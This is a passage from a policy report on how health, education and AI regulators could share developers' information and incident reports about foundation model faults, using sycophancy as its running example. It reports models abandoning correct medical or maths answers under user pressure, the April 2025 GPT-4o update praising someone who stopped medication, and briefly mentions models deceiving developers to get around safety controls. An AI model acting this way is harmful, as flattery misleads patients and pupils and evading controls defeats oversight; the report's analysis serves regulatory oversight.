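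A more critical analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) concludes that Article 78 favours secrecy in practice despite its balanced wording. It proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The criticism is less convincing for requests between authorities, since Article 75(3) already works on such terms. It is more convincing where an official is unsure whether a document is confidential, because officials are more likely to get into trouble for disclosing too much than too little.

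Two other rules in Article 78 could cause more difficulty. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess a risk or exercise their powers, so they cannot ask for all of a developer's test results in case some prove useful. They must also delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. If a device regulator closes its case in May and deletes the developer's results, it will not have them to compare with results for the next version in October. It can reduce this problem by recording its own conclusions and keeping the tests it ran itself.

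In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information unless a law authorises it. The FTC's gateway allows disclosure to other agencies for law enforcement, which could help a health regulator such as the FDA. Because the FDA enforces device law, it could ask to see what the companion chatbot companies told the FTC about flattery, if it wanted the answers for enforcement purposes. The US Department of Education would have a weaker claim because it has no law to enforce against the maker of an AI tutor.

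Sharing in the other direction looks even harder. Suppose a developer's master file at the FDA records that the model abandoned correct advice in 120 of 2,000 conversations. An FDA reviewer who realised that the same model teaches children might be unable to tell anyone outside the agency. The law treats the figure as the developer's secret, even though a school with a subscription to the model could find out roughly the same thing in a weekend.

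UK law has no single rule on when one regulator can share a developer's information with another. The Information Commission could disclose a developer's answers to the MHRA if it judged this necessary in the public interest, and a case involving chest pain would strongly support that judgment. The financial regulators would first have to check whether regulations list the MHRA as a recipient for that purpose. Two legal departments can easily spend a month working out which legal gateway allows disclosure, so a health regulator should find out before it has an urgent case.

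The developer's consent solves most of these problems. When an authority collects information, it could ask the developer to let named health and education regulators see it. Some developers would refuse, but many might prefer one agreement to three separate requests. Regulators can also share results from tests they ran as ordinary customers, if the developer's terms allow it, because those results are not the developer's secrets.

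### Financial authorities and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 financial authorities had an urgent reason to learn about a foundation model that none of them regulated. Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious weaknesses in software, including in every major operating system and web browser, and bank supervisors wanted to know what this meant for banks.

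Anthropic gave about 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, access to the model so that they could start fixing the weaknesses. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large Wall Street banks to discuss the model. Some US authorities were also believed to have access.

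Most European regulators had not been able to test the model, and some said they had been "left in the dark". François-Louis Michaud, head of the European Banking Authority, said of its response that the process was only starting. He said the authority had hired more cyber specialists since gaining power over banks' critical technology suppliers. But Anthropic was not on the EU's first list of those suppliers.

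Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and securities regulators from the G20 economies. By May, Anthropic had agreed to his request to brief the board's members on the weaknesses, according to Retail Banker International, which cited a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. Anthropic also agreed to give high-level briefings to some other institutions outside the United States, including the European Commission.

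| Group | What it got |
|---|---|
| About 40 organisations, mostly American | Use of the model |
| Some US authorities | Probably use of the model |
| Members of the Financial Stability Board | The promise of a briefing, about a month later |
| The European Commission | A high-level briefing, or the promise of one |
| Financial regulators in countries outside these groups | Nothing on record, apart from what Anthropic published |

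The informal route was fast by regulatory standards. It took a month, about as long as the AI Office would be given to answer a request under Article 75(3). Bailey did not need to show that anyone had broken a law, and he could obtain the briefing for many countries at once.

A briefing contains only what the developer chooses to present. Supervisors could ask questions, but as far as is known they had no right to see the underlying tests and could not penalize vague answers. They also could not secure wider access to the model, because Anthropic had agreed, at the White House's request, not to distribute it further. A European supervisor's access therefore depended partly on a foreign government. There were sensible security reasons for this restriction, since the model could help attackers as well as defenders.

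Health and education regulators would find this route harder to copy. Finance ministers spent a week in Washington discussing a threat to every bank, but they would be less likely to do so for an AI tutor that accepts pupils' wrong answers. School inspectorates also have no equivalent of the Financial Stability Board. Medical device regulators do have an international forum, and its members could at least ask a developer for a joint briefing.

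### What testing institutes can share

Public testing institutes may know more about a model's behaviour than any regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce. Both obtain special access to models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers.

Those agreements largely determine what the institutes can pass on. No British statute is known to stop the AI Security Institute from sharing its findings with the MHRA, but it has to keep the confidentiality promises it made to developers. An institute that broke such a promise might lose its early access. Employees of the American centre also have to comply with the Trade Secrets Act.

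The institutes can share their methods and their tests of publicly available versions much more easily than results from an unreleased model. The MHRA could therefore ask the institute to run a new test on the version inside the symptom-advice device. This would probably be more useful than asking for existing results, because the institutes concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

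US agencies have pooled expertise before. In November 2024 the centre's predecessor set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health to test models for national security risks. A similar group for everyday products could include the FDA and the Department of Education. The sector agencies would see the test results because they had helped to produce them.

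Future agreements could make sharing routine. A developer might let an institute tell sector regulators about any failure that could injure someone in a product already on sale, while keeping its methods and unreleased models secret. The institute would not need to disclose much. A single sentence such as "Test this version with patients who argue" would save the MHRA from devising the test itself.

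### The bills before Congress

Congress is considering proposals that would create a US authority with power over developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None was law in early December 2026. Each would establish a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

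The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so the new regulator would receive evidence while the developer could still change the model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator could discover that a model withdraws medical advice under pressure, months before a device maker rented it.

The FDA would benefit only if the evaluator could share its findings with the agency. The Trade Secrets Act would restrict what Commerce officials could disclose, so the final law would need to explicitly permit sharing with other federal agencies. State education departments would need a separate provision because they are not part of the federal government. Congress could copy two provisions from chemicals law, one requiring the evaluator to pass on information that another agency could use to prevent harm, and one allowing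 other agencies to nominate subjects for study.

A right to nominate subjects may be more important than a gateway for sharing information. A regulator that looks for catastrophic risks will not collect much about tutoring or symptom advice, and even a perfect gateway is of little use if nobody has asked the developer about those subjects.

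## Incident reports and who receives them

Incident reporting can inform a regulator about problems it wouldn't have known to ask about, because the law specifies which events a company must report, how soon and to whom. A device regulator could learn about the sycophancy fault this way. But most of these laws require a report only after serious harm, and reports about the model itself usually go to authorities that don't oversee hospitals or schools.

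### A wrong dose and a wrong lesson

Suppose the symptom-advice device also answers questions about over-the-counter medicines. A mother asks how much paracetamol she can give her toddler, and the device tells her the correct dose. She replies that her sister's doctor allows twice as much, and after her third message the device agrees with her. The same afternoon, the tutoring service agrees with a pupil that a quarter is larger than a third.

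A health regulator would probably file the first case as a medication error, and a school would treat the second as a poor maths lesson. Neither label shows that the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, so someone searching both sets of records would not find the common cause.

Four terms help to separate the fault from its consequences.

| Term | Meaning | Symptom-advice device | Tutoring service |
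|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A weakness in the model, whether or not it has caused trouble yet | Gives way to confident users | The same |
| Malfunction | An occasion when the product does not work as intended | Agrees to a double dose | Agrees that a quarter is larger than a third |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A pharmacist corrects the mother | A teacher corrects the pupil the next day |
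| Incident | An event that causes harm | The toddler needs hospital treatment | The pupil fails an exam on fractions |

Laws differ on whether near misses must be reported. US device makers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. EU device law covers incidents that "might have led" to death or serious harm, so the device maker might still have to report the error that the pharmacist corrected. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower, covering an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The toddler's hospital treatment might count under that definition, but the near miss would not.

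The Act's threshold for a "serious" incident is also unclear. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises it as vague compared with the OECD's work on the same subject. But the Commission's draft guidance gives "malfunction" a broad meaning. According to Hunton, a law firm, its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. A device that reverses correct advice would fit the last example.

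### Who has to report what

The table gives the main duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting | Device maker | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | Yes |
| EU device reporting | Device maker | Incident that led, or might have led, to death or serious harm to health | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | National device authority | Yes |
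| AI Act, Article 73 | Maker of a high-risk AI system | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Yes |
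| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public safety authority | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office within the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

US hospitals have a separate duty to report deaths and serious injuries connected with a medical device within ten working days. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer. In June 2025, Great Britain introduced device reporting deadlines similar to the EU's, with reports going to the MHRA.

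Sources disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. This reading has some support in the text, because the July amendments did not postpone Article 73. But they did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and it is hard to see how a company can have duties as the maker of a high-risk system before any system is classified as one. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* supports the later dates, since its list of rules enforceable from August 2026 omits those for high-risk systems.

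Companies also lack final guidance. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) came out that September and describes the reporting duty partly as an early warning system for harmful patterns. The final version was still unpublished in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

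Article 55 is further along, as it has applied since August 2025 and the Commission gained power to enforce it a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records that developers have had a standard reporting form since November 2025. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

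New York's law is not yet in force. In March 2026, the governor signed amendments that brought it closer to California's and gave the Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The maximum fine will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that deals with incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute notes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

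### Two reports about one death

Suppose a man in Germany dies of a heart attack in 2027 after the symptom-advice device reaches the correct advice and then reasons its way to different advice. The device maker learns of the death on 1 March and must report it to the German device authority by 11 March. The model's developer does not learn of it until 20 March.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives a developer that has signed it ten days to report to the AI Office after learning that its model was involved in a death, so the developer would report by 30 March. The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and any corrective action. If the problem remains unresolved, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of a resolution, including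 a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed.

That analysis would be very useful to the device authority. It might show that the model gives way after three objections on any subject. The code also calls for related patterns, including data on near misses. But the developer has to send this information to national authorities only "as appropriate", a phrase Article 55 does not define. The device authority could therefore end up with a detailed account of the patient but without the detailed account of the model that the AI Office has.

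The developer also has to find out about the death. The code commits it to telling downstream firms and users how to report serious incidents, but the device maker may not suspect the model. A maker that blames its own instructions could correct them, close the case and never contact the developer.

Article 73 would not bring the two accounts together. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, makers of medical devices will report only breaches of fundamental rights law through the AI Act, because device law already requires them to report injuries and deaths. They therefore avoid reporting the same death twice, but the rule requiring national authorities to tell the Commission about every serious incident under Article 73 may not apply to a death reported only under device law.

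### What reaches an education regulator

Almost no reporting duty applies when a tutoring service teaches a pupil something wrong. A pupil's misunderstanding of fractions is not serious harm to health, and no English law requires a school or software firm to report it to Ofsted. The AI Act would not require a report either, even if the tutoring service is a high-risk system.

A breach of fundamental rights law is the most likely exception. Suppose the tutor marks pupils' work and gives in much sooner to children writing in a second language, who then learn less and receive lower marks. If this amounted to unlawful discrimination, the tutoring firm would have to report it to the market surveillance authority, which would inform the national rights bodies. A schools inspectorate would receive the report only if it were one of these bodies or if one of them chose to pass it on.

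If the model's developer sells the tutor, such reports go to the AI Office under European Commission text on Article 75. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If a Portuguese pupil is harmed and the representative is in Ireland, the Irish authority is entitled to the information. The Portuguese authority might still get it through ordinary cooperation, but this rule does not guarantee that.

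California officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate" state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The FDA or California's education department could therefore receive one, though neither has a right to it. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and copies for the legislature may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the state will produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed.

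### Thresholds set for catastrophe

California would rarely receive a report about either product. National Law Review describes critical safety incidents as high-consequence events, such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The statute counts only large single incidents as catastrophes, so it excludes patient deaths that occur separately.

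The OpenAI hacking incident was much closer to lawmakers' concerns, but Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover it, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. In November the state announced further steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

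There is a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold, because an emergency office that received a report of every wrong chatbot answer would have no time to deal with an escaped model. Ordinary failures should therefore be reported to another body, but at present no body receives reports of most of them. Placing New York's office inside a financial regulator will not solve this problem, since the office will receive much the same kinds of report as an emergency office would.

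### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known public example of sycophancy would probably not have triggered any of the developer duties in the table. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and encouraging risky decisions. In one, it congratulated a person who said they had stopped taking their medication.

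OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions over the weekend and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. It published a short explanation the next day and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The company had made several changes at once, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this signal had weakened the main one that limited sycophancy.

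The release tests had not caught this. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update. It later said that this was the wrong decision.

The disclosure was unusually useful because OpenAI identified the version, the likely cause and the missing test within a week, in a document any education regulator could read. However, users had already made the problem public, so the case is weaker evidence that a developer would disclose a fault nobody else had noticed. OpenAI's account was also about ChatGPT, so a tutoring firm using GPT-4o through the API would still have had to ask whether its version had been trained on the same ratings.

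None of the developer duties in the table applied in April 2025. If the same thing happened now, OpenAI would have to report to the AI Office only if the update had led to serious harm, and California's threshold would almost certainly exclude the incident.

Quick withdrawal also makes investigation harder, because a device maker can no longer reproduce what happened to a patient once the developer has removed the faulty version. Under Article 73, the maker of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering it in ways that could affect a later search for causes. A device maker cannot ensure this when an outside developer updates the model. A sensible rule would let the developer withdraw the version from users immediately but require it to keep a copy for investigators.

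### Reports that never arrive or explain very little

Medical device regulators have decades of experience with compulsory reporting, and the record is not encouraging. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit body, estimated that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report device-related deaths and serious injuries. The estimate predates that requirement, so it doesn't give today's rate, but it shows how little a regulator may hear when reporting depends on busy staff.

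The reports that do arrive often leave the cause unclear. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, about a quarter. Another 148, about a third, contained too little information to tell.

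An earlier study, *More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023), looked at 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of the events. Errors in how people used the devices made up only 7%, but were about four times as likely to have caused harm as faults in the devices themselves. A label such as "AI error" would have hidden this difference.

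Both studies mostly cover older devices that analyse images or measurements. An error in a conversation would be harder to classify, because the patient's objections are part of the cause. A report that reads "device gave incorrect dose" might omit the objections, and a tester who repeated only the mother's first question would get the correct answer.

The American Hospital Association made a related complaint to the FDA that the reporting tool "simply has categories for malfunctions, injury or death", according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. This is slightly unfair, since device makers can also use more detailed problem codes and describe the event in their own words. But the form does not systematically collect the foundation model's name or version. Device makers' trade groups prefer the existing duties to handle complaints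 and correct faulty products to new rules. Those duties may well be enough for a maker to investigate its own device, but they do not help the FDA notice when several makers are investigating the same model.

Sycophancy probably goes unreported more often than most faults because the user is pleased with the answer. A pupil whom the tutor has just congratulated will not complain, and a patient who believes he has indigestion has no reason to tell anyone. Teachers, clinicians and staff who read conversation logs are more likely to notice it.

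Public databases fill some of the gap. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects cases mainly from news reports, and the OECD runs a monitor that finds them automatically in the press. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so that number reflects what journalists cover more than how often models fail. The entries can still alert an education regulator to a type of failure it had not considered. However, they rarely identify the exact model version, and regulators cannot calculate a failure rate from them because nobody knows how many similar conversations went well.

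### Four reports a month instead of one every ten weeks

Pooling reports from different sectors can partly make up for low reporting. Take a fault that appears once in 50,000 conversations, and suppose that products in one sector handle a million conversations a month. The fault will appear 20 times a month. If people report 2% of these cases, the sector's regulator will receive

1,000,000 × 1/50,000 × 0.02 = 0.4 reports a month,

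or about one every ten weeks. If ten similar sectors use the same model and pool their reports, they will receive four a month.

If reports arrive independently, a single regulator has a 67% chance of receiving none in a given month, compared with about 2% for the pool. An official who wants to see three similar cases before investigating would wait an average of seven and a half months using one regulator's reports, but only about three weeks using pooled reports. Developers can release several versions of a model in seven months, so a regulator relying on its own reports may start investigating after the developer has replaced the faulty version.

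These figures depend on the ten sectors using the same model equally heavily. If only five do, the pool receives two reports a month. Raising the reporting rate from 2% to 20% would help a single regulator as much as pooling with nine others, but experience with medical devices suggests it would be harder.

Pooling also brings together unrelated complaints. If each regulator receives 20 reports a month about AI products, the pool will hold 200, of which four concern this fault. Someone has to recognise that the wrong dose and the wrong lesson result from the same fault. This is possible if the reports record that the product first gave a correct answer and then withdrew it, but very unlikely if one is labelled only "medication error" and the other only "mathematics".

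### Reporting a danger before anyone is hurt

US chemicals law can require a company to report a risk before anyone is injured. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must tell the EPA if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The information might be an animal study or a pattern of symptoms among workers. The company must report even if it has no proof of the risk, and EPA guidance generally gives it 30 days to do so. It does not have to report information it knows the EPA already has.

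The EPA judges a risk by how serious and how likely the effect is. Companies cannot withhold a notice on the grounds that a chemical is useful or expensive to replace. The EPA publishes the notices without confidential details so that other agencies and competing manufacturers can learn from them.

An equivalent for foundation models might read:

> If a developer obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a model it supplies could seriously harm people in a foreseeable use, the developer must inform the AI authority within 30 days, unless it knows that the authority already has the information.

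Suppose the developer finds that its model abandons correct advice in 120 of 2,000 conversations where patients object to it. If its customers include medical software makers, the developer can foresee that someone will disregard urgent advice as a result. It would have to send the authority the model version, the conditions, the failure rate and a description of the test. The authority could then warn device regulators before any patient died.

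The tutor's fault would not qualify on its own, because a wrong answer about fractions seldom causes serious harm. But if the authority published a general description, such as "withdraws correct answers when users object", the tutoring firm and its schools could recognise the fault. The notice should therefore describe both the model's behaviour and the worst harm it might cause.

Every large model fails some tests, so developers could fairly object that they might have to file thousands of notices. The authority could reduce the number by setting the failure rates that trigger a notice for particular dangers, and by accepting one notice for each failure mode, with updates for later versions. A harder problem is that the duty covers only information a company obtains, so a developer could avoid it by not testing for dangerous faults. Chemicals law partly deals with this by letting the EPA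 order tests. A law for models would need a similar power or a short list of compulsory tests.

The duty also depends on companies reporting honestly. In 2005 the chemical company DuPont agreed to a settlement worth $16.5 million after the EPA accused it of withholding information about PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon. The information included evidence from 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. It became known two decades later, partly through documents from private litigation. The case shows that companies can break such a rule for years, but without the rule the EPA would have had much less to charge DuPont with.

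Section 8(c) of the same Act imposes a less demanding duty, which is to keep records of complaints alleging significant harm to health or the environment. Companies must keep them for 30 years if an employee's health is involved and otherwise for five. The EPA sees these records only if it inspects or requests them. The EPA's *Consolidation of Certain Reporting and Recordkeeping Under Section 8* estimates that about 13,600 companies spend roughly 59,000 hours a year on this duty, or a little over four hours each. A large AI developer would receive far more complaints than a typical chemical company, but it could sort them with its own models. A regulator investigating the toddler's overdose could then ask for every complaint that the same version had changed its advice.

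### When an outsider finds the flaw

Researchers, teachers and patients can find flaws without working for any company in the supply chain. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to output passages of its training data by asking it to repeat a word forever. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published their findings about 90 days later. Security researchers commonly give a company this much time to fix a weakness before publishing it.

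*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that outsiders need a similar system for reporting other AI flaws. It proposes a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and a way to send reports to every company that may be affected. Sending reports to every affected company matters for the two invented products, because a teacher who finds the fault in the tutor would normally tell only the tutoring firm.

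California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027, according to IRMI. Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. These official channels would suit a researcher who believed a developer had broken the law, but they are a poor fit for one who had simply found that a model gives bad advice.

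The CVE list is a useful precedent from conventional software. Since 1999 it has assigned identification numbers to publicly known security weaknesses, and a hospital can look up a number to find out whether its systems are affected. A sycophancy flaw would be harder to catalogue, since most models occasionally agree with users when they shouldn't. The entry would have to include a repeatable test and a failure rate for each version. Waiting 90 days to disclose the flaw publicly would also make less sense than it does in security, since a device maker can add a fixed rule for chest pain the same day it learns of the problem.

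### How regulators could share reports

A common form would be the cheapest improvement. Device makers, schools and developers could continue to report to their usual authorities but answer a few of the same questions:

- Which model and version produced the answer, and through which cloud platform?
- Did the product give a correct answer first?
- What did the user write immediately before it changed?
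- Has anyone reproduced the failure with the model alone?
- Did it cause harm, or could it have done?

Adding five questions to an existing form is a modest burden, though companies may object that they already have too many forms. The Commission's template for developers already includes questions about the model and the chain of events. Some device makers will not know the exact model version, but if they answered "unknown", the regulator would at least know to ask the developer.

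Authorities could also copy reports to sector bodies. The AI Office, for example, could send every report of a death involving medical advice to the device authority in the country concerned. Confidentiality rules would limit what it could include, but a few lines naming the model version and the failure would usually be enough to prompt a test. Developers might worry that a preliminary report would lead 27 authorities to act before anyone had established the cause. The AI Office could mark such reports as unconfirmed and follow up when the root cause analysis arrived. Copying would help less with schools, because few reports concern them.

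A central hub would go further by collecting reports from every sector and looking for shared causes. It could combine them with reports from designated cloud suppliers, and it would be the natural place to do the pooling calculation. The main objection is that it could become a large archive that nobody reads. It would need staff who understand models, and clinicians and teachers who can tell whether an answer was dangerous. It would also need a duty to send warnings back, or the device regulator would spend time filing reports and get nothing in return. A sensible start would be a small hub that handled only cases in which a product's maker suspected that the model was at fault.

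A fourth design is protected voluntary reporting, which is used in aviation. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The regulator generally does not use them to punish people, and it may waive a penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many about events in which nobody was hurt.

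A similar system for AI could collect the near misses that compulsory reporting leaves out. A nurse could describe how the device changed its advice, and an engineer at the tutoring firm could report a pattern in the logs without first persuading a manager. Patients' groups might reasonably fear that companies would use such reports to escape punishment. The aviation system deals with this by protecting people who make honest mistakes while leaving accidents to investigators. An AI system could protect the engineer's report and still hold the firm responsible for failing to act on a fault it knew about.

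The number of reports would be a poor measure of which model was safest, because volunteers would not report evenly. For example, a firm that encouraged its staff to report would look worse than one that did not. Ten accounts of an AI tutor giving in to pupils would still justify an education regulator running 200 test conversations to estimate a failure rate, which the reports could not provide.
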